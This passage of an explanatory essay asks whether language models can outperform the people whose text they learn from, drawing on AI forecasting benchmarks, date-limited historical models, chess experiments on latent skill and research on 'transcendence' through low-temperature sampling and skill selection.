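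*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) introduced the test and found that the models outperformed the experts. BrainGPT, a model with extra training on neuroscience papers, did even better. Both models and experts were right more often when they were confident. A proposed explanation is that the evidence for a new finding is scattered across decades of noisy, related studies, more than a person can take in. On this account, the models apply methods neuroscientists already have to more papers.

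Language models' success on BrainBench may partly reflect patterns that have little to do with the brain. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* found that models trained on scientific text in reverse order do just as well on the benchmark, which it takes as a sign that language models are general pattern learners. An altered abstract might be slightly less coherent than the original, and a model could use that difference to pick the original without assessing which result is more plausible. A model could also have memorized the original if it was in the training data, although using recent abstracts reduces that risk.

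The test is also much easier than Yudkowsky's. The model only has to choose between two supplied findings, so a correct answer conveys at most 1 bit of information. A model continuing the text after a 2020 title would have to produce the question, the method, the numbers and the finding itself.

### Forecasting the news

Questions about the future, such as whether a state will restrict the building of data centres before September, remove the problem of leaked answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation, points out in its description of ForecastBench that no model's training data contains the outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute runs this benchmark, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. According to Hindustan Times, a 2015 study found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters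 could 60 days ahead.

ForecastBench uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way. Some questions, such as whether a share price will rise, come from databases. Others come from prediction markets, where people bet on elections, wars and other one-off events.

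In the benchmark's first comparison, on 200 questions, the superforecasters clearly beat every model. Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* later put the superforecasters' lead at 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of progress in AI, and extrapolated that models would catch up in November 2026. Models seem to have caught up earlier than that. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

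A small real difference in accuracy could easily exist even though the results were "indistinguishable". For Cassi the p-value was 0.41, so if the two were equally accurate, a gap at least as large would appear by chance 41 per cent of the time. The institute also last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. They and current models have therefore answered entirely different questions, and the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The institute acknowledges that this adjustment gets less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

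Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, makes these points more strongly. In the spring, its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) put the score on market questions at about 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI. It also reported that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary ranking in March, but only one still did in April, after more questions had been settled. A participant in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* warned that with so many AI entries, one will eventually beat the human score by luck.

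*The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), measures forecasters against a simpler standard, the market price. ForecastBench gives entrants the current price on market questions, so they could just repeat it. As of 11 August 2026, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and Dominus calculated that 442 had done worse than the price. After Dominus allowed for the number of tests, none had clearly beaten it, though a Cassi system and the superforecasters' median came close. A market price pools the judgement of many bettors and is harder to beat than most of them are individually.

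Live competitions avoid the old baseline. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus with hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth. The questions ran for up to four months and covered topics such as the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. But Hindustan Times notes that the people who enter the cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

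Metaculus also runs a stricter contest between AI bots and ten professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score per question of a team of the ten best bots against the Pros, where zero is a tie.

| Season | Bot team against the Pros | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
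| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The last gap is tiny compared with the variation between questions. Still, when Wilson ranked people and bots individually, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten. The best people are still level with the best machines or slightly ahead of them. Ordinary forecasters fell behind earlier. The median member of the public ranked second on ForecastBench in late 2024, just below the superforecasters, but had fallen to 22nd by October 2025.

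### What the software around the model adds

The leading forecasters all combine language models with other software, called a scaffold. Cassi's scaffold breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for news on each, and discards irrelevant or outdated results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model uses their reasoning to produce a final probability. Other companies add data. Mantic, a British start-up, buys access to paywalled datasets, and Preseen is trying to score news pundits by their track records.

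Scaffolds help, but most of the progress comes from the models. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) cited an estimate that a scaffolded system performs about as well as an unassisted model will nine months later. By November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* put the lead at about six months. Elaborate engineering isn't essential. Jeffrey Liang says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the bot that won the Metaculus Cup. It beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. In Metaculus's spring tournament, eleven bots used the same model with different search set-ups, and their scores were too close to rank.

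Combining forecasts helps only if the forecasts are good. In the summer contest, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, far worse than the team of ten.

Developers can also test a bot repeatedly on the same past event. They give it only the information available before the event, record its forecast, change its instructions and run it again. People can't practice this way, because once they know how an election ended, they can't forget the result and try again.

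The forecaster at Telling the Future thinks that AI judgement is generally worse than human judgement, but that models make up for it by being thorough. He writes that a model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the files of Ethiopia's electoral board. If the forecaster is right, the forecasting results are weak evidence against version (c), the claim that a model cannot acquire an ability no writer showed. The model is using a human method, looking up past frequencies and adjusting them, but it works faster and with more material.

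The evidence also covers only one kind of question. About a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Nobody has had time to test AI forecasts of events decades ahead. Both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI, where extrapolating from past frequencies seems to work badly.

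### Models that stop at a date

Running Yudkowsky's experiment on papers requires a model that knows nothing from after a certain date. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a current model to pretend doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge, especially where the later event has only a causal link to the question. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports that models prompted to write as people of the past gave unconvincing results. Depending on the model, up to 20 per cent of the outputs contained disclaimers such as "I am not familiar with this as of 1914". The paper concludes that only training from scratch on old text guarantees a model free of anachronism.

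Several groups have now done this. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of text from before 1913. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a larger model, talkie, with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including newspapers, patents, scientific journals and court cases.

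Levine and colleagues measured talkie's loss on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. The loss rises for events after 1930, most steeply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. One would expect this pattern if the model's training text were less and less informative about later events, but unfamiliar vocabulary also raises the loss. A description of a satellite launch, for example, is hard to predict both because the event is new and because the words used to describe it are new.

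Levine and colleagues also tested whether a model whose training text predates digital computers could learn to program. They showed talkie some short Python programs and gave it 100 attempts at each new problem. It solved far fewer than an identical model trained on web pages, which include code. All its correct programs were single simple lines or small changes to the examples. In the most striking case, talkie was given a function that encoded a message in a Caesar cipher with a shift of five, and wrote the decoder by copying the function and changing a plus to a minus. Levine and colleagues take this as a hint that the model understands inverse functions. Talkie's training text contained no Python, but people were writing and decoding Caesar ciphers long before 1931.

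Physics would be a more impressive test. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *GPT-1905*, a model with 3.29 billion parameters, is suited to a similar test on special relativity, because its training text covers Max Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron but stops just before Einstein's papers of 1905.

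The developer of a sister model, GPT-1900, trained it by reinforcement learning to explain experiments that contradict 19th-century physics, such as the photoelectric effect. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* reports a score of 0.58 for one version on the project's own physics test. Even a perfect score would fall short of what Hassabis asked, because someone who knew the later physics chose the experiments, and the training rewarded the model for finding fault with the old theory. Physicists in 1900 had to decide for themselves which of many odd results mattered.

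An experiment in astronomy also had a negative result. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) took a model with 110 million parameters, trained it further on texts that put the Earth at the centre of the universe, and found no evidence that such a model could reason its way to a moving Earth. The model sometimes wrote that the Earth moves, but it had done so more often before the geocentric training, so it probably picked up the idea from its general training data.

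No date-limited model has yet derived a major later discovery. These models are small, and talkie's training text amounts to less than 1 per cent of the 30 trillion tokens that LeCun gives as usual. Much of that text is also poorly transcribed, because software had to read it from scanned pages. In controlled tests, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on such transcriptions reached only 30 per cent of the performance that the same computing power achieves with human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. They estimate that well over a trillion tokens of historical text exist, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That model was far weaker than today's, so if a historical model of similar ability failed to find relativity, the failure would be weak evidence about what larger models could do.

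If a model of this kind ever produces Einstein's equations, the opposite worry will be that it saw them in training, and researchers will have to check for that first. Despite filtering, talkie learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War, probably from modern introductions and footnotes in old books, or from misdated documents. Later training adds more modern influence. Levine and colleagues used a current Claude model to judge talkie's answers, and a smaller version wrote in listicles after this stage.

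## The difference between what a model can predict and what it writes

A model that predicts people well does not necessarily write better than they do. Suppose a pupil answers 7 × 8 with 54 nine times out of ten, and with the correct 56 otherwise. A model that gives 54 a probability of 90 per cent and 56 a probability of 10 per cent has an average loss of 0.47 bits on the pupil's answer. A model that reverses the two probabilities usually gives the correct answer, but its average loss is 3 bits. Pretraining favours the first model, which writes 54 nine times out of ten when sampled at temperature 1. A lower temperature makes it write 54 even more often.

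### The actress and her part

Yudkowsky explains the difference between what a model can predict and what it writes with the example of an actress who knows you well enough to predict which mistakes you will make. If she plays you on stage, she will make those mistakes too, but that doesn't mean she is as prone to error as you are. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, he distinguishes predicting human error, which GPTs are trained to do, from imitating it.

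The comparison depends on the actress being able to do better if she stopped acting. But a model might also predict 54 because its own arithmetic is muddled in the same way, and then it would have no better answer to give. As Kulveit points out, a predictor may simply copy the process that produces systematic errors.

Yudkowsky thinks predictors mostly don't work by imitating what they predict. A person predicting how a flint handaxe will chip, for example, does not behave like a flint. He also guesses that working out exactly who is speaking is harder than saying what that person says. These arguments are about predictors in general, so researchers have to look inside a particular model to find out whether it resembles the actress or the muddled pupil. They have done this with models that play chess.

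### Predictors and simulators

Yudkowsky ends his post by denying that GPTs are simulators. The term comes from janus, a pseudonymous writer who in 2022 compared a language model to the laws of physics. Those laws determine how a rock falls and how a bird flies without resembling either. Similarly, a model's learned rules determine how a text continues, whoever appears in it. The same model can produce a careful physicist in one conversation and a believer in a flat Earth in the next. On this view, a character can be less capable than the model that produces it, but not more.

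The two views therefore agree about the ceiling claim, since a foolish character isn't evidence of a foolish model under either one. They differ on the goal of training. "Simulator" suggests a system trained to produce a believable character and keep it going, while Yudkowsky's "predictor" is trained to put as much probability as possible on a word that somebody else has already chosen.

One commenter on the post saw no real conflict between "predictor" and "simulator", because the network alone can be called a predictor, and the network together with the sampling software can be called a simulator. Another commenter replied that the difference still matters, and used hashes to show where the two descriptions lead to different expectations.

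### Why a trained predictor writes invalid hashes

The commenter gave the earlier example of a trained model that prints a random-looking hash and an unrelated word, even though it could pick the word first and hash it. The commenter said the model would do this even if it had its own source of random numbers, which it could use to produce lists that nobody could tell from real ones.

The list of a million words shows why. Suppose a model that can hash a given word but cannot search the list picks a word in advance and gives the resulting line a probability of c. It spreads the remaining 1 − c as it would without a plan, at a cost of 148 bits for the pair. In training, the planned word matches the real one only once in a million lines, so the average loss is approximately

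(1 − 10⁻⁶) · [148 + log₂ 1/(1 − c)] + 10⁻⁶ · log₂ 1/c.

This is lowest when c is one in a million, which is the chance that the plan is right. A line sampled from the model is valid about as often as the model follows its plan.

| Probability given to the plan | Average loss per line | Valid lines when sampled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 148 bits | Practically none |
| 1 in a million | 0.0001 bits lower | 1 in a million |
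| 50% | 149 bits | Half |
| 99% | 154.6 bits | 99% |

A model that writes valid lines half the time has a higher loss than one that almost never does. Training lowers the loss, so it pushes the model towards writing invalid lines. Because every line in the human list is valid, the best available predictor of this kind writes a worse list than any of its sources.

A third participant objected that raising the chance of a correct guess from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁰ is still an improvement. It is, but the gain is far too small to make the model follow its plan often. The participant also argued that a model might carry the strategy over from easier cases. This could matter where earlier text makes the word predictable. If the context makes "hello" 90 per cent likely, the model minimises its loss by giving the line with the hash of "hello" a probability of 90 per cent, and most sampled lines will be valid.

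The obstacle disappears if the model can write in a different order. With a chain of thought, it can write a word, compute the hash, then copy both into the answer with the hash first. This requires no new knowledge if the model could already hash a word accurately.

### Asking for a wiser writer

A prompt can imply what kind of writer the model should imitate, so a user can try to get better text by implying a better writer. Some early users of GPT-3 reported better answers when they told it to simulate a much smarter version of itself. In his 2023 interview with Patel, Sutskever went further and suggested asking the model what someone of great insight and wisdom would do, with the idea that it could extrapolate to a person wiser than any who exists.

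The idea is plausible because a model is trained on text by writers of many skill levels. Someone who had studied games by beginners, club players and masters might notice what changes from one level to the next and guess how an even stronger player would move.

But a predictor has to predict how the text would actually continue. In real books, the words after "the wisest woman who ever lived replied" come from an ordinary novelist, so the best prediction is an ordinary novelist's idea of wisdom. A chess rating is a more reliable label than "wise", but only within the range of the data, because a rating of 3,500 in a collection of human games is most likely a typing error.

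Sutskever's suggestion therefore holds only if the model has learned what separates stronger from weaker writers, and if extrapolating from that difference leads to real skill beyond that of the strongest writers. Chess experiments support the first condition much better than the second.

### Raising the skill of a chess model

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models on 16 million chess games from the website Lichess. The models received only the moves, one character at a time, without the rules or the players' ratings. Karvonen then trained a simple classifier to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050, using the larger model's internal activations. It was right 90.5 per cent of the time, compared with 69.3 per cent when it used activations from a network with random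 weights. The model had evidently learned to estimate the players' skill, which helps in predicting their moves.

To make the model play better, Karvonen averaged its activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players. This gave a list of numbers, called a skill vector, that can be added to the activations during play. The model played against Stockfish's weakest setting, rated about 1300.

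From the normal starting position, adding the vector raised the larger model's win rate only from 69.6 to 72.3 per cent, while subtracting it cut the rate to 11.9 per cent. Adding the vector helped much more in games that began with 20 random moves, raising the win rate from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent. This is probably because random moves look like terrible play, so the model predicted more of it. The skill classifier labelled 99.4 per cent of 4,000 such games as low-skill.

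The model could therefore play much better than it did in those games, but not better than the players it learned from. By the usual rating formula, winning 72.3 per cent against a 1300-rated opponent corresponds to a rating of about 1470, while the average in the training games was 1690. Karvonen also found that adding too much of the vector made the model produce illegal moves and random characters. Adding more of the vector is the closest the experiment comes to Sutskever's extrapolation, and it failed, although almost any large enough change to a small network's activations would probably break the network.

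*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) looked more directly for knowledge that a model has but doesn't show in its output. It studied Maia-2, a chess network that predicts human moves from the position and the players' ratings. Maia-2 is not a language model, but the rating works like a request for a certain level of skill. The researchers collected over a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when given the lowest rating and finds the best move when given a higher one.

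The researchers first checked whether a low rating removes knowledge from the network. They used simple classifiers to detect 172 facts about a position, such as whether a piece is under threat, from Maia-2's activations. The classifiers were right about 96 per cent of the time, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating. The information needed to notice a threat was still in the network when it predicted a move that ignored the threat.

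Jiao and colleagues then tried to make Maia-2 choose the better moves. In one test they strengthened the internal features associated with the relevant fact. In another they retrained only the last layer, which turns the activations into a choice of move and contains 8.2 per cent of the network's parameters. The table gives the share of positions in which Maia-2 chose the best move.

| Rating given to Maia-2 | Unchanged | Features strengthened | Last layer retrained |
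|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Retraining can add knowledge as well as reveal it, so the researchers ran a stricter test that trained the last layer only on activations produced at the highest rating. The model still chose the best move 80.0 per cent of the time at ratings below 1200. When the researchers strengthened randomly chosen features instead, it chose the best move only 16.3 per cent of the time.

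Here the network does resemble the actress. But Jiao and colleagues selected positions that Maia-2 already solves at a higher rating, so it would have played every good move they recovered if set to that rating. The 172 facts also describe only the current board and leave out calculation several moves ahead. The researchers do not claim that language models work the same way.

### When a model reads its own mistakes

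Yann LeCun has a different reason for doubting that good prediction leads to good writing. In training, a model predicts the next token of a text that a person wrote. In use, most of the text before it soon consists of its own output. If each token has a chance e of being a mistake that the answer can't recover from, an answer of n tokens contains no such mistake with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ.

If e is 0.1 per cent, a 1,000-token answer is correct 37 per cent of the time, and a 10,000-token answer is correct about once in 22,000 attempts.

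One participant in the debate over Yudkowsky's post defended this argument with a chess example. When asked to analyse a game, ChatGPT would at some point write that the queen had been captured when it was still on the board. Chess books do not contain that mistake, so the model's training text had no examples of what comes after it. ChatGPT continued as if the queen were gone, and the analysis got steadily worse.

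Karvonen's random openings suggest another way for mistakes to multiply. Once a model plays a bad move, that move becomes part of the text it predicts from. The move is evidence that the player is weak, so a model that is good at predicting weak players will then predict more bad moves.

Other participants questioned whether sampled text drifts so far from the training data. One argued that a user's prompt is also unlike most of the training data, yet models handle prompts well enough. The same person proposed testing this by having ChatGPT play several games of chess in a row. If errors pile up, its play should get worse with each game and end in gibberish.

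The formula's weakest assumption is that no mistake can be undone. Suppose each token has a 0.1 per cent chance, e, of taking an answer off track and, if the answer is already off track, a 1 per cent chance, r, of bringing it back. As the answer gets longer, the chance that it is on track levels off at r/(r + e), which is about 91 per cent here. Whether LeCun's objection holds therefore depends on how often models correct their errors.

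In early 2023, language models seldom corrected their own mistakes. The defender of LeCun's argument asked ChatGPT to check whether its chess moves were legal, and reported that it almost never changed its answer. Reasoning models, which companies began releasing in late 2024, write a long chain of thought before answering, and in it they often make a mistake, note that something is wrong, and try again. Longer chains of thought have tended to make these models more accurate on difficult problems in mathematics and programming, whereas the formula predicts that they would make them less accurate.

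Still, a model can recover from a mistake only if something reveals it, such as a contradiction in a proof or a failed test in a program. A misremembered date in a biography may be consistent with everything around it, and the rest of the text will then build on the error.

### The skill that sampling leaves out

This gives some support to version (b) of the ceiling claim, that a model's text cannot be better than its best source, but only for plain sampling. The pupil's 54 illustrates the theorem by Zhang and colleagues that a model sampled at temperature 1 does no better than its average expert. The hash list shows that a model with limited computing power can do even worse than all its sources.

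Neither example shows a limit on what the model has learned, so neither supports version (a) or (c). A model that writes 54 may be able to list the other sums this pupil will get wrong, which few teachers could do reliably. Researchers can also read the model's probabilities directly instead of sampling, as testers do on BrainBench. Jiao and colleagues conclude that a test under one set of instructions can understate a model's ability. They recommend varying the instructions and checking whether small changes to the model bring out better performance.

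## How a model trained by imitation can outperform every source

A model that only imitates its sources can outperform the best of them, without further training, when sampled at a low temperature. Zhang and colleagues named this effect transcendence. Wherever it occurs, version (b) of the ceiling claim is false.

### What counts as outperforming a source

The definition uses a reward r(x, y), the score for giving answer y to question x. It could be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward of f, which can be a source or a model, is

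R(f) = E[r(x, y)],

where x is a random test question and y is an answer drawn from f(y|x). A model f̂ trained on the answers of k sources transcends them if

R(f̂) > max(R(f₁), …, R(f_k)).

A model transcends a person by beating that person's average over the whole test, so it can transcend a chess player just by leaving out the player's occasional blunders.

Proposition 1 of the paper is the averaging result from earlier, which rules out transcendence at temperature 1 if every source answers the same questions equally often. Proposition 2 covers low temperatures. Close to zero, the software always picks the model's most probable answer, and Zhang and colleagues prove that a low enough temperature produces transcendence exactly when always picking that answer beats the best source. The model's probabilities are the average of the sources' probabilities, so picking the most probable answer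 amounts to a vote among the sources.

### A vote among chess players

Suppose many players face the same position, which has one right move and six wrong ones. Each player finds the right move 40 per cent of the time and plays each wrong move 10 per cent of the time. A model trained on their games learns the same probabilities. At temperature 0.5, the software squares them, which gives 0.16 for the right move and 0.01 for each wrong one. The right move's share is then 0.16 out of 0.22, or 73 per cent.

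If the players instead all make the same wrong move 60 per cent of the time, lowering the temperature makes the model worse.

| Temperature | Right moves if errors are spread over six moves | Right moves if all errors fall on one move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

The players are equally good in both cases. The right move wins if it is more common than any single wrong move, so it can win with far less than half the vote. If 30 per cent of the moves fell into the trap and the other errors were scattered, the right move would still win with 40 per cent.

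A vote among sources can pick the right move even when each source is usually wrong, provided they make different mistakes. Suppose two players each choose the right move 45 per cent of the time and a mistake the other 55 per cent, but one player's mistake is timid and the other's is reckless. A model that learns the average of the two gives the right move a probability of 45 per cent and each mistake 27.5 per cent, so at a low temperature it almost always chooses the right move.

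One source is enough if its errors are random (Proposition 3). Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) had already shown this in *Who Said What*, using images of handwritten digits. Before training a small neural network, they replaced a share of the correct labels with random wrong digits. The network misread 1.01 per cent of new images when trained on correct labels, 2.29 per cent when half the labels were wrong, and 8.23 per cent when 80 per cent were wrong. Even with 80 per cent wrong, the true digit was still the most common label for an image, with 20 per cent of the labels compared with about 9 per cent for each wrong digit.

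Each image kept the same single label throughout training, so the network must have pooled the labels of images that looked alike. This matters for language models because text rarely repeats a question word for word hundreds of times, but it often contains hundreds of similar questions.

Real experts also contradict themselves. Guan and colleagues used eye photographs that doctors had graded for diabetic damage. Two doctors gave the same image the same grade only 55.4 per cent of the time, and a doctor who saw an image again repeated the earlier grade 70.7 per cent of the time. Some of that inconsistency is probably random, and a model could remove it, but an error that most doctors make on the same kind of image would remain.

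### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on chess because ratings measure players and models on the same scale. They started from about a billion games played on Lichess between January and October 2023 and made three training sets, one each for players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. They trained ChessFormer, a transformer with about 50 million parameters, on each set to predict game records one character at a time. The records contained the moves and the result but no ratings, and the model never received the rules or a picture of the board.

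Each model played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish. The researchers had first measured the Lichess ratings of those levels at about 1550, 1840 and 2140. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500, although the 1000 model's rating is nearer 1450 in another passage of the paper. Even at the lower rating, the 1000 model should take about 93 per cent of the points against the best player in its data, and the 1300 model should take about 76 per cent against the best in its own. Neither model surpassed its sources at temperature 1, as Proposition 1 predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass its sources at all.

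To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers examined 100 games played by the 1000 model at the low temperature. They used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move and after 100 alternative moves sampled from the same model at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance by 2.15 percentage points on average, from 37.8 to 39.95 per cent. Much of the gain came from a small share of positions, some of which improved by more than 5 points. The model chose Stockfish's top-ranked move 29.6 per cent of the time, up from 22.6 per cent. It still missed the best move in most positions, and it got stronger mainly by avoiding a few serious blunders.

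Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues reported the same effect in an earlier network in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*. They trained nine versions of Maia, each to predict the moves of players at one rating level between 1100 and 1900. Every version played above the level of its training games. Anderson and colleagues compare playing the 1100 version to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

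Size alone doesn't explain the ceiling near 1500, because a network of ChessFormer's size appears able to learn stronger play from move records. In *CHSM8* (2026), a newer chess transformer beat the ChessFormer trained on players up to 1500 by 363 rating points, but beat Karvonen's 16-layer model by only 166. Karvonen's model therefore appears to be about 200 points stronger than that ChessFormer, though it has the same number of parameters and reads games in the same format. It learned from better players, but other differences may have contributed, since the two teams trained their models separately.

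### Why better players left less to gain

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the 1500 model failed because its sources made mistakes that were too similar. A player rated 1000 often plays like a 1500 who makes random slips, and a vote removes those slips. But players rated 1500 share weaknesses that a careless 2000 would not have, such as missing the same kind of long plan.

To check this, the researchers measured how much players disagreed in the same position. They divided the entropy of the players' moves by the logarithm of the number of legal moves, so the result ranges from 0, when everyone plays the same move, to 1, when all legal moves are equally common. For example, White has 20 legal first moves. If half the players chose one and half chose another, the entropy would be 1 bit, and the result would be 1 divided by log₂ 20 (about 4.3), or about 0.23.

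Average disagreement fell as the rating limit rose. But the researchers could measure it only in positions with more than 100 recorded moves, and each training set had about 3,000 of these positions. They come mostly from openings and endgames, since nearly every middlegame position in the data occurs only once. With three training sets, the researchers also couldn't separate the effect of disagreement from the effects of everything else that changes with skill.

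A simulation was a cleaner test because the researchers could control how much the sources disagreed. Five artificial sources each used their own distorted copy of the correct rule to sort points into ten classes. A model trained on their answers outperformed the best source when the distortions were large and the temperature was low. Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures improved language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. That result supports the idea that low temperatures remove errors, but the experiment didn't compare the models with the people who wrote their training text.

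*Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a general reason for the fall in diversity. Most tasks can be done perfectly in only a few ways but moderately well in many. The paper also warns that such variety usually interferes with ordinary imitation learning, and it adds reinforcement learning to filter out the bad examples. Variety can still help an imitator, but only if the imitator has some way of discarding errors. Low-temperature sampling is one way, and it works only if the sources don't tend to make the same errors.

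### Voting on moves and voting on answers

Low temperature applies the vote to each token separately, which can go wrong in a long answer. Suppose 40 per cent of a model's solutions to a problem begin with a method that leads to a wrong answer. The other 60 per cent are split equally between three methods that lead to the right answer. At a low temperature, the model begins with the most common method every time and is always wrong. If software instead collects many solutions at temperature 1 and takes the most common final answer, the right answer wins with 60 per cent of the vote.

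*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) used this second kind of vote with the open model gpt-oss-120b in a mathematics contest. The score was 38 at temperature 0.5, 40 at 0.8, 39.3 at 1.0 and 37 at 1.2. The differences are small, but they show no benefit from lowering the temperature. The model's wrong answers were scattered over many values, which helps a vote succeed. Giving each attempt a different prompt to increase the variety lowered the score. At temperature 1 the attempts were already almost independent, so there was little for extra variety to improve.

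Companies also train such models by methods other than imitation, so the contest does not test whether the skill of the people who wrote the training text limits a model's ability. It does show that the way a system combines a model's samples affects how much of the model's ability appears in the result.

### Sources who know different things

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* uses the term "skill denoising" for the removal of random errors, and tests it alongside two other routes, skill selection and skill generalisation. Its experiments use an invented world with about 25,000 people, places and other entities and 54,500 facts, such as where a character called Glimmerhold died. Simulated sources write paragraphs about this world, and some of what they write is false. The researchers train a model on the paragraphs, then ask it to complete sentences about the true facts. Because the world is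 fictional, the model cannot have learned the answers in pretraining.

In the denoising test, each source knew a random 20 per cent of the facts and held a random false belief about each of the others. After further training on paragraphs by 100 such sources, GPT-2 answered correctly over 80 per cent of the time when it always chose the most probable token, but its accuracy stayed close to 20 per cent at temperature 1. For a typical fact, about 20 sources agree on the truth while the other 80 are spread over many false answers, so the truth is the most common answer. With only five sources, the most common answer would often be wrong, because none of the five would know the truth for a third of the facts.

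Skill selection relies on people writing mostly about what they know. Suppose a doctor answers 90 per cent of medical questions and 50 per cent of legal ones correctly, and a lawyer does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 70 per cent. If the doctor writes 80 per cent of the medical answers in the training data and the lawyer 80 per cent of the legal ones, a model at temperature 1 scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50, or 82 per cent, which beats both sources. Proposition 1 no longer applies, because the two don't answer the same questions equally often. If these shares were reversed, the model would score 58 per cent.

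For two sources a and b, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* proves that selection at temperature 1 requires

E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) · (g_a(x) − g_b(x))] > 0,

where r_a(x) is source a's expected reward on question x and g_a(x) is the share of answers to x that come from a. The better source on a question must tend to be the one who writes about it more. Meeting this condition is not enough, though. A source who is better at everything and also writes more satisfies it, yet any answers the model takes from the weaker source can only pull it below the better one.

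In the selection experiment, each source knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts, concentrated in certain areas. A number α set how closely sources kept to those areas. A source with a chance s of being right about a fact wrote about it with probability

p = αs + (1 − α).

At α = 1, sources never wrote about facts they were certain to get wrong, while at α = 0.8 they wrote about such facts 20 per cent of the time. The model's accuracy rose with α. With enough sources, it was almost perfect, even when each source knew only 1 per cent of the facts.

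The paper introduces selection as a remedy for misconceptions that non-experts share, but its simulated sources still make random mistakes, which are much easier to overcome. Suppose one source in 100 knows a fact and the other 99 all believe the same falsehood. At α = 0.8, the falsehood appears about 20 times for every appearance of the fact, so it wins a vote. The expert prevails only when non-experts hardly ever write on the subject. Subjects that only specialists discuss are therefore good candidates for selection, unlike medical myths and popular history.

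A model that succeeds by selection can at best match the leading specialist in each field. It can outperform all of them only on a test that covers several fields, as a chatbot does when it can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky. Whether a model can outperform the best source in a single field remains an open question.

### Questions no source could answer

Skill generalisation means answering a question whose answer no source knew. Suppose one source knows who wrote a film and another knows which award that writer received. Neither can say which award the film's writer received, but a model trained on text from both has the two facts needed to answer.

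The researchers tested this with a 1-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2. It learned the single facts almost perfectly, along with 80,000 examples of two-step facts that a single source covered in full. On two-step questions that needed facts from different sources, it was right 34 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for always naming the most common entity of the right type. Rephrasing the single facts in several ways raised accuracy to 37 per cent, but rephrasing the two-step examples made no difference.

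Accuracy passed 60 per cent when the model wrote down the intermediate answer, here the writer's name. In the paper's terms, the chain of thought turns generalisation into selection, because it splits the question into two single-step questions, each of which some source could answer.

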